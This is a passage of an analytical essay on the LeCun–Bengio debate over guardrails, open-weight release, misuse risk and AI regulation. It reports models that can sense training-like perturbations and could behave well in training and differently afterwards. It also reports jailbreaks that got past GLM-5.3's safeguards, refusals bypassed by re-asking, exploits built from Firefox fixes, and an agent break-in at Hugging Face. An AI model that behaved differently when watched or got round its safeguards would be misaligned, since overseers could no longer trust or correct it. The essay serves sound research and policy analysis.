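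Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. If an agent takes 17,600 actions, the number Hugging Face counted in the July break-in, and each has an independent 0.01 percent chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is about 83 percent. The guardrail would therefore have to judge long plans as well as single steps. Bengio also requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, because a more capable agent might find a way around it.

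### What LawZero has to show for it

LawZero's main technical result is a formal safety argument from July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor. By this they mean one that would let a particular harm past the guardrail with a probability above a set limit. They prove that, under their assumptions,

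$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

*R* measures how rare dangerous predictors are before training. It is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

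They expect *R* to be tiny because a complicated harm would require the predictor to underestimate the danger on many questions while keeping its answers consistent with each other, and random errors almost never produce that pattern. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training rewards harm, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

Nobody has measured *R* or *C* for a real system. Much of the argument depends on labelling sources, but so far there is only a list of requirements for doing this, not a finished algorithm. The proof doesn't cover misuse, mistakes caused by too little data, questions designed to fool the predictor, or agents built on top of the predictor. Bengio and his co-authors admit that the network might encode information it can't put into words, which would make hidden goals harder to find. LawZero describes the result as a formal case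 that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

LawZero's experiments so far deal mostly with existing models. In one that it lists among its research, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while they processed a particular sentence. When asked which sentence it was, the models often answered perfectly. Some of the disturbances imitated dropout, a method developers have used during training, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained and could then behave well in training and differently afterwards. This supports Bengio's worry about current models but doesn't show that Scientist AI works.

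Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. For now, LeCun and Bengio both defend designs that outsiders can't test.

### The Facebook exchange of February 2026

In February 2026, LeCun and Bengio argued on Facebook about goals. LeCun said that everything useful has an objective. Bengio replied that he opposes implicit goals, and that one can "of course" use a non-agentic predictor to build an agent.

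In one sense LeCun's remark is true even of Scientist AI, whose training objective is to bring its probabilities as close as possible to the correct ones. But that objective concerns only its answers. Bengio wants to keep out goals that include a preference about what happens in the world, and this one includes none.

Bengio's reply was consistent with his April 2025 talk, in which he had already suggested that non-agentic AI could be a first step towards safe agents. This position does bring him close to LeCun, whose design also depends on engineers writing down the goals.

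But the reply leaves out half of Bengio's argument. If nearly every goal makes self-preservation useful, an explicit goal can be dangerous too, even though people can inspect it. Bengio therefore needs the guardrail even for agents whose goals are fully explicit.

### How to turn a predictor into an agent

The 2025 paper explains the conversion. A short program asks the predictor what an agent would do to reach a goal, carries out the answer, adds the result to the next question and repeats. If *hₜ* is the record of everything so far, one way to choose the next action is

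$$a_t = \arg\max_a P(\text{goal} \mid h_t, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{harm} \mid h_t, a) \le \varepsilon$$

where ε is the highest risk of harm the builder accepts. The program provides everything the design left out: a goal, a memory and the ability to act.

This is very close to the stricter version of LeCun's planner, with probabilities in place of costs. Instead of writing each guardrail, engineers could write a general rule in ordinary language and use the predictor to identify what breaks it. A good predictor might flag a knife on a low bench, even though nobody had written a cost for one.

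Byrnes's objection to LeCun also applies to the combination, because the search will tend to find actions whose danger the predictor underestimates. The 2026 proof doesn't resolve this problem, because it excludes agents of this kind.

Some critics object that useful predictors become agents anyway, either because training will create hidden goals or because people will build a loop that lets them act on their predictions. The 2026 paper offers an untested answer to the first concern. Bengio agrees with the second, and developers have already built similar loops around LLMs.

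Bengio requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so whoever builds one has also built a predictor that could power a similarly capable agent. Scientist AI could therefore reduce the risk of accidents while still giving dangerous people a better component for building agents.

### Would agents win in the market?

Companies buy agents because agents do work that a system that only gives probabilities would mostly leave to a person. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this incentive. They cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars, and they expect competition between companies and between countries to favour more autonomous systems.

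They argue, in part, that science needs fewer agents than people think. A predictor could suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between competing theories, and people could run them. That might work in a laboratory, but it doesn't help a company that wants software to handle its invoices.

The guardrail is a better answer, because companies can keep their agents. According to Be Giant, its first job will be to check systems such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, so LawZero is building its first product on the assumption that companies have already chosen agents. Bengio doesn't want a permanent ban on AI that acts, either. *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably* (Pomeroy and Whiting, January 2026) quotes him as expecting AI that acts in the world but has "a kind of internal inhibition".

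Even so, a guardrail costs money. It needs computing power for every check, slows the agent down and sometimes blocks a harmless action. A company that leaves it out would have faster and cheaper agents, at least until something went wrong. Bengio and his co-authors see global coordination as the only way out of a race between companies to cut safeguards. The market objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt that companies will adopt Scientist AI voluntarily, but it also gives Bengio a reason to want rules.

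### Why a safe design does not make release safe

If LawZero succeeds in building a predictor with no goals and then publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power could run the loop, choose the goal and leave out the guardrail.

Bengio's design thus has the same gap as LeCun's. The 2025 paper acknowledges this and says that laws, regulation and international treaties are needed alongside technical measures.

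If conversion is easy, those laws have to cover who may turn a powerful predictor into an agent and what that agent may connect to. *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* (Kervin, 2026) describes one such rule, from the open letter that Bengio and Hinton joined in October. The rule would block internet access by default for models capable of hacking, limiting their affordances without reducing their intelligence.

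A company that runs a model on its own servers can follow such a rule, and an inspector can check that it does. The rule is much harder to enforce when thousands of people have private copies. This matters less for weak models, because an agent built from a weak predictor is also weak.

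## How much danger does releasing a model's weights add, and can it be undone?

The case against publishing a powerful model's weights rests on the claims that the model gives misuse uplift, meaning it helps people do harm they could not otherwise do, and that nobody can take the weights back. Each claim is weak without the other, though people often treat them as one. OpenAI could not recall every copy of GPT-2 today, but few people worry about this because GPT-2 can't do much harm. A model that could help someone build a virus would worry people less if its developer could switch off every copy as soon as something went wrong.

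Few people dispute that published weights can't be recalled. How much they help someone cause harm is an empirical question, and the answer differs between biology and hacking and goes out of date within months.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and already released models allow:

$$\Delta = E[\text{harm} \mid \text{release}] - E[\text{harm} \mid \text{no release}]$$

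*E* is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Both terms include the harm that people can already do with search engines, textbooks and older models, so a model can be dangerous and still have a marginal risk near zero.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, came close to that. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found before release that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on troubleshooting and hands-on knowledge relevant to biological risk. But open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, so gpt-oss added little to what people could already download.

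The weakness of this measure is that each release raises the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases can add up to a large one even if each release looks acceptable. If each of 20 releases raises the risk by 5 percent over the one before, the risk ends up about 2.7 times as high as it started (1.05²⁰).

### What a novice can do in a laboratory

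In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of whether LLMs help novices with the laboratory skills needed to make a virus. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without LLMs. The other 77 could also use the best LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests) switched off. Participants had to find their own methods and materials for five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence.

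Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent), a null result. The LLMs often supplied wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The LLM group did better on some lesser measures. It had more success at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent, just short of statistical significance). More of its members also reached each of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, except one. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

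The trial is good evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot couldn't turn an amateur into a virologist over a summer, but with only nine successes among 153 people, it can't rule out a doubling of the success rate. It also didn't test people who already had laboratory training. By December 2026, anyone could download a model that outperformed the trial's models on general benchmarks.

Results from written tests are more alarming. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) concludes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models now do better than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. The trial suggests that such scores can overstate what a beginner will manage in a laboratory. Uplift studies done entirely on computers have the same limitation. For example, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave 57 novices written and coding tasks, which can show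 whether LLMs help people find answers but not whether those people could keep a cell culture alive.

### What a model can do to a web browser

A software attack requires no laboratory work, so if a model can do most of the work, the attacker needs little more than a target and some money for computing. The strongest evidence on hacking therefore comes from tests of the models themselves. These tests don't directly measure how much a model helps an attacker, because no comparison group attempts the same attack without one.

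Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) and their colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI describe one such test in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and attackers can use that code to find the flaw in the meantime. The researchers gave published fixes for the Firefox browser to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. With about $1,000 of computing, the model turned them into working attacks and compromised six recent Firefox releases. If a victim simply loaded a web page, an attacker could have read their files and stolen their saved passwords.

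In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts but failed against protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so the comparison needs some caution. But they also cite a US government assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

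The danger depends on a model's price as well as its ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker with a small budget could afford many more attempts with it.

These tests still fall short of real attacks because AISI's simulated networks have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Closed models can also be misused. Bengio pointed out to Transformer that attackers, allegedly a group backed by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's Claude Code in late 2025. The marginal risk of an open model is therefore the risk it adds beyond that of closed models, and it seems clearly larger in hacking than in biology.

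### Why agency doesn't matter here

In the Firefox test, GLM-5.3 ran as an agent. But uplift doesn't require one, because the person who misuses a model supplies the goal.

Specialised biology tools are a good example, since many of them only make predictions or propose designs. According to BISI's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23 percent of the best-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those are fully open source. Only 3 percent of the 375 tools surveyed have any safeguards.

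Bengio's case for limiting the release of dangerous models would therefore survive if he turned out to be wrong about agency.

### What a developer gives up

A developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer watch for abuse, ban abusive users, fix a weakness for everyone at once, or withdraw the model.

Some protections stay inside the model, mainly its training to refuse harmful requests. People who hold the weights can often reverse that training. AISI's testers had little need to do so with DeepSeek's model, because it refused tasks only occasionally and they got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

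The developer can still publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Websites that host models can delete their copies, which the safety report describes as a significant barrier to casual misuse. Deleting them won't stop a determined person who already has a copy or can find one elsewhere.

Closed models also have weaknesses. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that sophisticated attackers who get ten attempts can still bypass safeguards about half the time. Someone could also steal a closed model's weights, which would be as irreversible as publishing them. According to the 2026 report, there were no known, publicly confirmed thefts up to December 2025. The advantage of a closed service is that its developer can respond after a failure.

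### How far tamper-resistant training has come

Releasing weights would be much safer if developers could build protections that survive modification. One promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. According to the 2026 safety report, this can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added later, though the model may also lose some useful abilities.

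Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. A developer may be able to leave out specialised virology and lose little else, but finding a software flaw in order to fix it requires most of the knowledge an attacker needs.

OpenAI used some of these techniques for its gpt-oss models and also ran a worst-case test, in which it retrained the models as an attacker might. It reported that the retrained models stayed below its threshold for high capability. This is a better test than asking an unmodified model dangerous questions, because it measures what an attacker could make of the weights. But it covers only the methods OpenAI tried, and people will keep inventing new ones after the release.

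Other researchers have shown that bad actors can disable safeguards by retraining models on harmful examples, and according to the safety report, it is uncertain how well tamper resistance works in the real world. For now, tamper resistance can make misuse harder, but a developer can't rely on it to make a dangerous model safe to publish.

### A decision that nobody can reverse

Suppose a developer has a new model that will stay useful for 24 months (all numbers are invented). Publishing the weights would benefit society by 10 units a month. A closed service would bring only 6 units a month, because fewer people could adapt the model. With probability *p*, the model is dangerous and also does 50 units of harm a month under either kind of release. People discover the harm after two months. The developer can then shut down a closed service, but published copies keep doing harm for the full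 24 months.

The developer could also run a closed service for two months and publish the weights only if the model proves harmless. The values are as follows:

| Choice | Model is harmless | Model is dangerous | Expected value at *p* = 5% | Expected value at *p* = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 240 | −960 | 180 | 60 |
| Closed service only | 144 | −88 | 132 | 109 |
| Closed for two months, then publish if harmless | 232 | −88 | 216 | 184 |

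Publishing at once and keeping the model closed are equally good when

$$240 - 1200p = 144 - 232p, \qquad p \approx 9.9\%$$

Publishing at once is better than permanent closure below that probability and worse above it. The choice between them also depends on the size of the harm. At *p* = 5 percent, closure becomes better once the harm exceeds about 93 units a month.

At *p* = 15 percent, publishing immediately still has an expected value of 60. A developer who asked only whether the benefits outweigh the harms would therefore publish immediately, even though that is the worst of the three options.

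If someone could recall the weights after two months, publishing at once would be worth 240 − 320*p*, which is more than permanent closure whatever the value of *p*. In this example, the only reason to keep the model closed is that a release can't be undone.

Waiting two months loses only 8 units if the model is harmless, so it is better than publishing at once whenever *p* is above about 0.9 percent. This assumes the danger would become apparent in that time. A closed service with working safeguards might not reveal what people could do after removing them, so the developer would also have to test modified versions.

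Z.ai did something like this with GLM-5.3. It warned that the model was unusually good at exploiting security flaws and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. What Fasano and colleagues found a month later shows that two weeks were not enough to produce strong safeguards, and perhaps no delay would have been.

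The calculation changes if a rival will publish an equally capable model in four months whatever the developer does. Only the benefits and harms of those four months then count, because the later ones will come anyway. Publishing at once is now worth 40 − 200*p* and waiting two months is worth 32 − 120*p*, so the break-even probability rises from 0.9 percent to 10 percent. This reasoning is sound for a single developer, but if two developers each publish because they expect the other to, together they may cause a release that neither would have chosen alone.

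### How long the world has to prepare

People can measure how soon a rival catches up, at least for past models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open model's score on a general index and finds the first day when a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a closed model from 93 days earlier. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights a month before, so the gap grows between open releases and shrinks when a new one appears.

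Epoch AI uses its own general index, while *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by Mozilla, which advocates openness, compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. AISI's tests and a separate Epoch AI index measure hacking ability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise the index's result in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag of the best open models |
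|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 93 days (177 for the best US open model) |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Open models are thus about three or four months behind closed ones in general and perhaps half a year behind in hacking. AISI had measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It is hard to judge whether the gap is still narrowing, because the two cyber measures use different tests and Epoch AI warns that some of its scores rest on only a few tests. All these figures are counted from a closed model's public release, and companies may have had the same ability in private before then.

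An open model that is only a few months behind closed models can still be much less capable. In July 2026, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on a benchmark built from 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's engine. The Decoder gives an average of 76.2 percent for the leading US models. Closed models had jumped ahead in April, but by October GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, close to the 165 of Claude Mythos Preview, one of the two models behind the April jump.

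Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, so that they could find flaws before attackers had a similar model. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is the best argument that a lag is useful. But somebody has to repair each flaw and get the repair to every user, which may take a browser maker a few weeks, while a hospital with old equipment may need more than six months. The Firefox experiment also shows that a published repair can help attackers.

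Even less can be done in half a year to prepare for biological threats. The safety report lists defences such as screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks early and stockpiling vaccines. Governments can hardly build these from scratch in that time, so they would have to start before they knew which model would make them necessary.

The short lag also weakens the case for restraint by a single company. If one developer withholds its weights and the others don't, the world probably gains only a few months.

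### The safety report's position

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious than either man. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and although Bengio chairs the project, it makes no specific policy recommendations, so it doesn't call for a ban on open weights.

The report says open weights give less wealthy groups access to models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. People can adapt them to neglected languages or run them on their own machines without sending private data to a company. If a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, the report accepts that these benefits may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

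The report's one firm recommendation is that developers of open-weight models should not release them without evaluating the risks. They should run the usual tests for closed models, plus tests that account for people retraining the model and removing its protections. The report also acknowledges that marginal risk is hard to estimate in advance, and that it is unclear who should be responsible for harm when someone other than the developer has modified the model.

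LeCun could accept nearly all of this for today's models, but he would disagree about how often such an evaluation should end in a refusal.

### LeCun's replies

In his 2024 conversation with Lex Fridman, LeCun argued that an LLM adds little for someone trying to make a weapon who already has a search engine and a library, and that following instructions in a laboratory is much harder than finding them. The trial by Hong and colleagues supports both claims. Its internet-only group, the baseline he had in mind, did about as well as the group with LLMs.

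The reply works less well for hacking. In the Firefox experiment, the information was already available because Mozilla had published the fixes. GLM-5.3 did the skilled work of turning a fix into an attack, cheaply enough to repeat. LeCun treats a model as a source of information, which was a fair description of most chatbots in 2024.

LeCun also believes that the same AI will help defenders, who will keep pace with attackers. Some evidence supports this too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier open model from Z.ai, to help defend itself during the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compares models on work such as writing rules to detect attacks. On every measure, the best open model scored within 0.04 of the best closed one on a scale from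 0 to 1.

But attackers and defenders don't benefit at the same speed. A critic quoted by The Next Web notes that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Defenders can also benefit without a public release, as Anthropic's selected partners did. But a company then decides who counts as a defender, which adds to the concentration of power that LeCun fears. The safety report describes the balance between attack and defence as uncertain, and cites one study suggesting that in biology attackers already have the advantage and AI may increase it.

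His remaining reply draws on open source software, where many people can inspect the code and find its faults. Open weights allow more outsiders to study a model, and some of AISI's safety research requires access to the weights. According to the safety report, this wider access makes it more likely, but not certain, that someone will find harmful flaws.

The comparison with software is weaker in two respects. Programmers can find faults by reading code, but nobody can do that with a model's billions of weights. Programmers can also usually repair the faults they find, and most users want the repair, whereas someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to install a safer version. Outsiders did examine GLM-5.3 and showed within about a month of its release how easily its safeguards failed, but by then Z.ai could no longer withdraw the model.

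## What does open release protect against?

Nobody can withdraw published weights. That is a danger if the model turns out to be harmful, but it protects people who depend on the model. A government can quickly cut people off from a closed model. On 12 June 2026, the US government blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by shutting out all its customers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The order also applied to foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff, Fortune (2026) reported.

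*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing its national security concerns. Customers began to regain access the next day.

A hospital that had built a service on Fable 5 would have lost it for more than two weeks, but the service would have kept running if it had used an open model on the hospital's own machines. Much of LeCun's case for openness is about this kind of dependence on a model that someone else controls. He could make that argument even if he were wrong about whether people can control AI.

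### Why LeCun wants many assistants

LeCun's main worry is who controls information. In his keynote at UN Open Source Week on 23 June, he predicted that people would carry AI assistants everywhere in smart glasses and ask them nearly all their questions. He also said that no AI system is unbiased, according to a United Nations transcript of the speech. If a handful of companies supply the assistants, their choices about politics, values and language will reach almost everyone. He wants many different assistants for the same reason a democracy needs many newspapers.

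Most countries can't afford to train a good LLM, so he wants them to adapt an open one to their own languages and needs. Delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica agreed with him at the event, according to *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026).

Openness also helps science, because researchers can examine and improve a published model, while with a closed service they mostly see its answers. Eric Xing, whose university trains its own models from scratch, made this argument on a Davos panel with Bengio, calling openness a natural style of research (transcribed in Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence*, 2026). Yejin Choi, another AI researcher on the panel, added that sharing lets organisations without huge data centres build small models for their own needs. LeCun saw developers do this with Meta's Llama models.

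LeCun expects AI to follow the history of the internet. In the late 1990s, a company that wanted to start a website had to buy proprietary machines and software from firms such as Sun Microsystems. A few years later, most companies had switched to open-source software on ordinary hardware. He calls the same outcome for AI "inevitable".

Open-source software has a less encouraging history than LeCun suggests. It made starting an internet company much cheaper, but it didn't stop Google and Meta, which also used it, from coming to dominate what people find and read online.

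### The printing press

LeCun likens limits on access to AI to limits on the printing press in the 15th century, and calls them "medieval obscurantism". TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (18 June 2026) reported that at VivaTech, a trade fair in Paris, he applied the comparison to the US order. He said that printing let people read the Bible for themselves and made them smarter, and that generative AI is making people smarter now. He accepted limits for safety but not limits on the spread of knowledge.

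The comparison is a good warning about censors, because a government that decides who may use a source of knowledge can easily start protecting itself instead of the public.

The comparison to the printing press works less well as a description of AI. An AI agent can carry out instructions that a printed manual leaves to the reader. A downloaded model is also shaped by its developer's choices about training data, whereas a press lets its owner print anything. In that respect the model is more like a book than a press, although whoever downloads it can modify it.

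LeCun's claim that LLMs add little to what a library already offers is also in some tension with his statement, in the same UN session, that they speed up and widen access to knowledge. If that is as valuable as printing was, it could be valuable to attackers too, especially in hacking.

### What Project Tapestry has achieved

LeCun acknowledges that open weights leave most people out of the important decisions. "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process," he says in *Project Tapestry*, from the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition where he is chief science adviser. His Tapestry project is meant to include more people in those decisions by having partners jointly train one model, which each partner may then adapt.

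In each round of training, every site starts with the same weights, trains on its own data and sends back its updated weights, which a central system merges. The simplest rule, called federated averaging, is

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

where *wₖ* are the weights from site *k*, *nₖ* is the amount of data it trained on, and *n* is the total. Suppose an Indian site trains on three times as much text as an Australian one. If the Indian site returns 0.2 for some parameter and the Australian site returns 0.6, the merged value is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. The site with more data has more influence on the shared model, unless the partners agree on another rule.

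On 1 September 2026, the AI Alliance announced that four sites in India, Australia and the United States had trained shared models without moving any training data. It also reported that when the sites merged their weights half as often, the result was about a third worse for the same amount of training. The Indian site, which had better hardware than the Australian one, finished first and took in only a couple of its partner's updates. Keeping the data on site doesn't fully protect it, because a shared model can memorise private data and reveal it later. The AI Alliance lists this among the project's hard problems.

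The most awkward finding for LeCun is that further training a model on material from a particular culture changed its answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. LeCun's remedy for bias is for each community to adapt a common model, which works only if such training changes more than survey answers. This is an early result, and the project is now trying to close the gap between survey answers and behavior.

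The AI Alliance planned to have a small base model by the end of 2026. It expects to attempt a frontier-scale model in summer 2027 at the earliest, and only if it has enough computing power, data and money. LeCun told the UN that such a collaboration could surpass proprietary systems, but Tapestry hasn't yet given any country a replacement for them.

### Depending on Chinese models

Until then, a country that wants a strong open model will probably download a Chinese one, because the best American open models lag further behind. At VivaTech, LeCun praised Chinese developers for publishing their weights and called the closed American approach a fundamental flaw.

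AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, a news digest, cites a Hugging Face report that its site hosts more than three million public models. Qwen3.8-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, received over 13,000 likes there in its first month. These figures show a lot of interest in open models, but they don't measure how many businesses or public services rely on them.

Price is a clearer reason to use them. The same digest lists a million output tokens at $4.40 for GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, and $50 for Fable 5, a closed one. If a ministry answered ten questions a day from each of a million farmers, at 300 tokens per answer, it would use 3 billion tokens a day. That would cost about $13,000 with GLM-5.2 and $150,000 with Fable 5. Fable 5 may give better answers, but a poor country might not be able to afford them. Even open models may be too expensive for some uses. LeCun says running costs must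 fall by a factor of 20 to 100 before Indian farmers can widely use assistants in smart glasses.

A downloaded Chinese model gives a country some independence, but only against certain kinds of pressure. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a proposal that Bengio co-wrote, list five ways in which a leading AI power could exploit countries that depend on it. Open weights help with some of them:

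| What the leading power could do | Does running a downloaded model prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Steal data | Mostly, if the data stays on the user's own machines |
| Restrict the service | Yes, for copies that people already have |
| Withhold its most capable models | No |
| Build its values into the model | Only as far as further training can change them |
| Impose bad terms of trade | Partly, since users can choose who hosts the model but still need chips |

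The protection against restrictions also weakens with time. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, existing copies would keep working but would soon fall behind newer models.

### Bengio's global public good

Bengio also fears concentrated power. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), he describes both this danger from strong actors and the chaos that weak actors could cause. Open weights can reduce the first risk while increasing the second.

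In his talk on Scientist AI, Bengio imagines that a couple of countries and a few companies have superintelligent AI and have made it safe by solving the technical problem of control. They could still use it to dominate everyone else economically, politically and militarily. Other countries' economies might collapse because they couldn't compete.

Bengio's remedy is to manage advanced AI as a "global public good". He wants states to manage it together for everyone's benefit, instead of leaving it to markets and national rivalry. This could include keeping some models away from most people. Economists use "public good" differently, for something that nobody can be prevented from using and that one person's use doesn't diminish. Published weights fit that definition fairly well.

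At Davos in January 2026, Bengio said that open models were then doing more good than harm. But he thinks a biologist obviously shouldn't publish the DNA sequence of a virus that could kill half the people on the planet, and that the same applies to a model that could design such a virus. Once models can become weapons, he wants a few of them, with control divided so that no single government or company is in charge. He cites the European Union and the treaties on nuclear weapons as precedents.

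In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, Bengio had already suggested a fallback in case regulation fails. In comments to a US advisory committee, he explained that a network of laboratories would help a coalition of democracies prepare defences against rogue AI.

The nuclear precedent is less reassuring for countries outside the leading group. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states, and all its other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. A similar AI treaty might prevent catastrophic misuse, but it would also confirm the concentration of power that both LeCun and Bengio fear.

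LeCun can also point to the June order, in which one government decided who could use a model without giving other countries a say. Bengio could fairly reply that he wants to replace this kind of unilateral control. But the shared institutions he has in mind don't exist yet, so a country choosing an AI system today has to compare open weights with closed services that a foreign government can cut off.

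### A model that helps researchers and attackers

Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in hospital software. A small university team could use it to protect its country's hospitals, and a ransomware gang could use it to attack them.

LeCun would probably publish the weights, because he is certain that defenders are stronger than attackers. Under Bengio's approach, several countries might control the model through a joint board. The university team would apply to use a monitored service, and the board could cut off anyone who misused it.

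Supervised access would give the team most of what it needs to protect the hospitals, and the researchers could study the weights directly at a secure site. But if they wanted to examine software that one of the controlling governments uses to spy on journalists, that government could press the board to refuse, or it could read the records of what the team asked. Open release would let both the researchers and the gang run private copies of the model without anyone's permission.

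The board could reduce this problem by giving written reasons for refusals, allowing appeals to an independent court, and withholding its records from member governments. These rules would help only if the governments obeyed them.

For the hospital model, a reasonable compromise is to give defenders early access, let them repair the worst flaws and then publish the weights. This is much less attractive for a model that can design a pandemic virus, because nobody can repair people's immune systems in a few months. Xing objected at Davos that the idea behind a nuclear bomb is public too, but that people can't build one without special materials and laboratories. Controls on laboratories and DNA suppliers may likewise stop many attackers. Judging whether they would stop enough of them requires estimating the risk, however strongly one believes in openness.

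### Who has the computers?

Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's computing capacity for AI, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent. Publishing weights doesn't change these shares. A company with a thousand times as many chips as a ministry can run roughly a thousand times as many copies of the same model.

A rival's advantage in computing power matters fairly little for LeCun's worry about information, because a citizen needs only one assistant that a foreign company doesn't control, and a small model may be good enough. It matters a great deal for Bengio's worry about domination, because thousands of extra copies of a model can do more research, find more software flaws or design more weapons. Open release therefore protects people better against control of what they read than against a rival with far more computing power.

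Training AI models is harder to spread across countries than using them. Countries outside the United States and China together have only about 10 percent of the world's computing capacity. Abecassis and colleagues think mid-sized economies could probably build frontier models in the next few years if they pooled their computers, but would need much more investment to keep up. Their plan resembles Tapestry and might run into the same difficulty with unequal hardware. LeCun told the UN that he was secretly hoping for a crash in AI investment, which would leave cheap chips for projects like his.

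A more radical proposal, made in September 2026 in *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026), is a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. This would immediately give outsiders the best commercial models, including any dangerous ones. But the law would exempt models used only internally, so a company could keep its best model for itself and would have a new reason to do so.

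## Should the law govern AI models or only their uses?

A law forcing companies to publish weights would regulate developers. LeCun would rather leave developers free and regulate what people do with AI. More than a year before ChatGPT, he told the news agency AFP that he generally favoured "regulating a particular application rather than a technology", according to The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021). His example was facial recognition, which EU data protection agencies wanted to ban for identifying people in public places. According to Energy Daily, LeCun pointed out that it can also help people open bank accounts in countries with no simple way to verify identity.

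News coverage often blurs the choice between regulating AI models and regulating their uses. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count over 1,200 AI bills that US state lawmakers introduced in 2025, on subjects from deepfakes to rogue AI, and complain that the media call them all "AI legislation".

### The tool view in steps

LeCun's position, the tool view, rests on four premises and a conclusion:

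1. A general technology is neither safe nor unsafe in itself.
2. Harm comes from a particular use of it.
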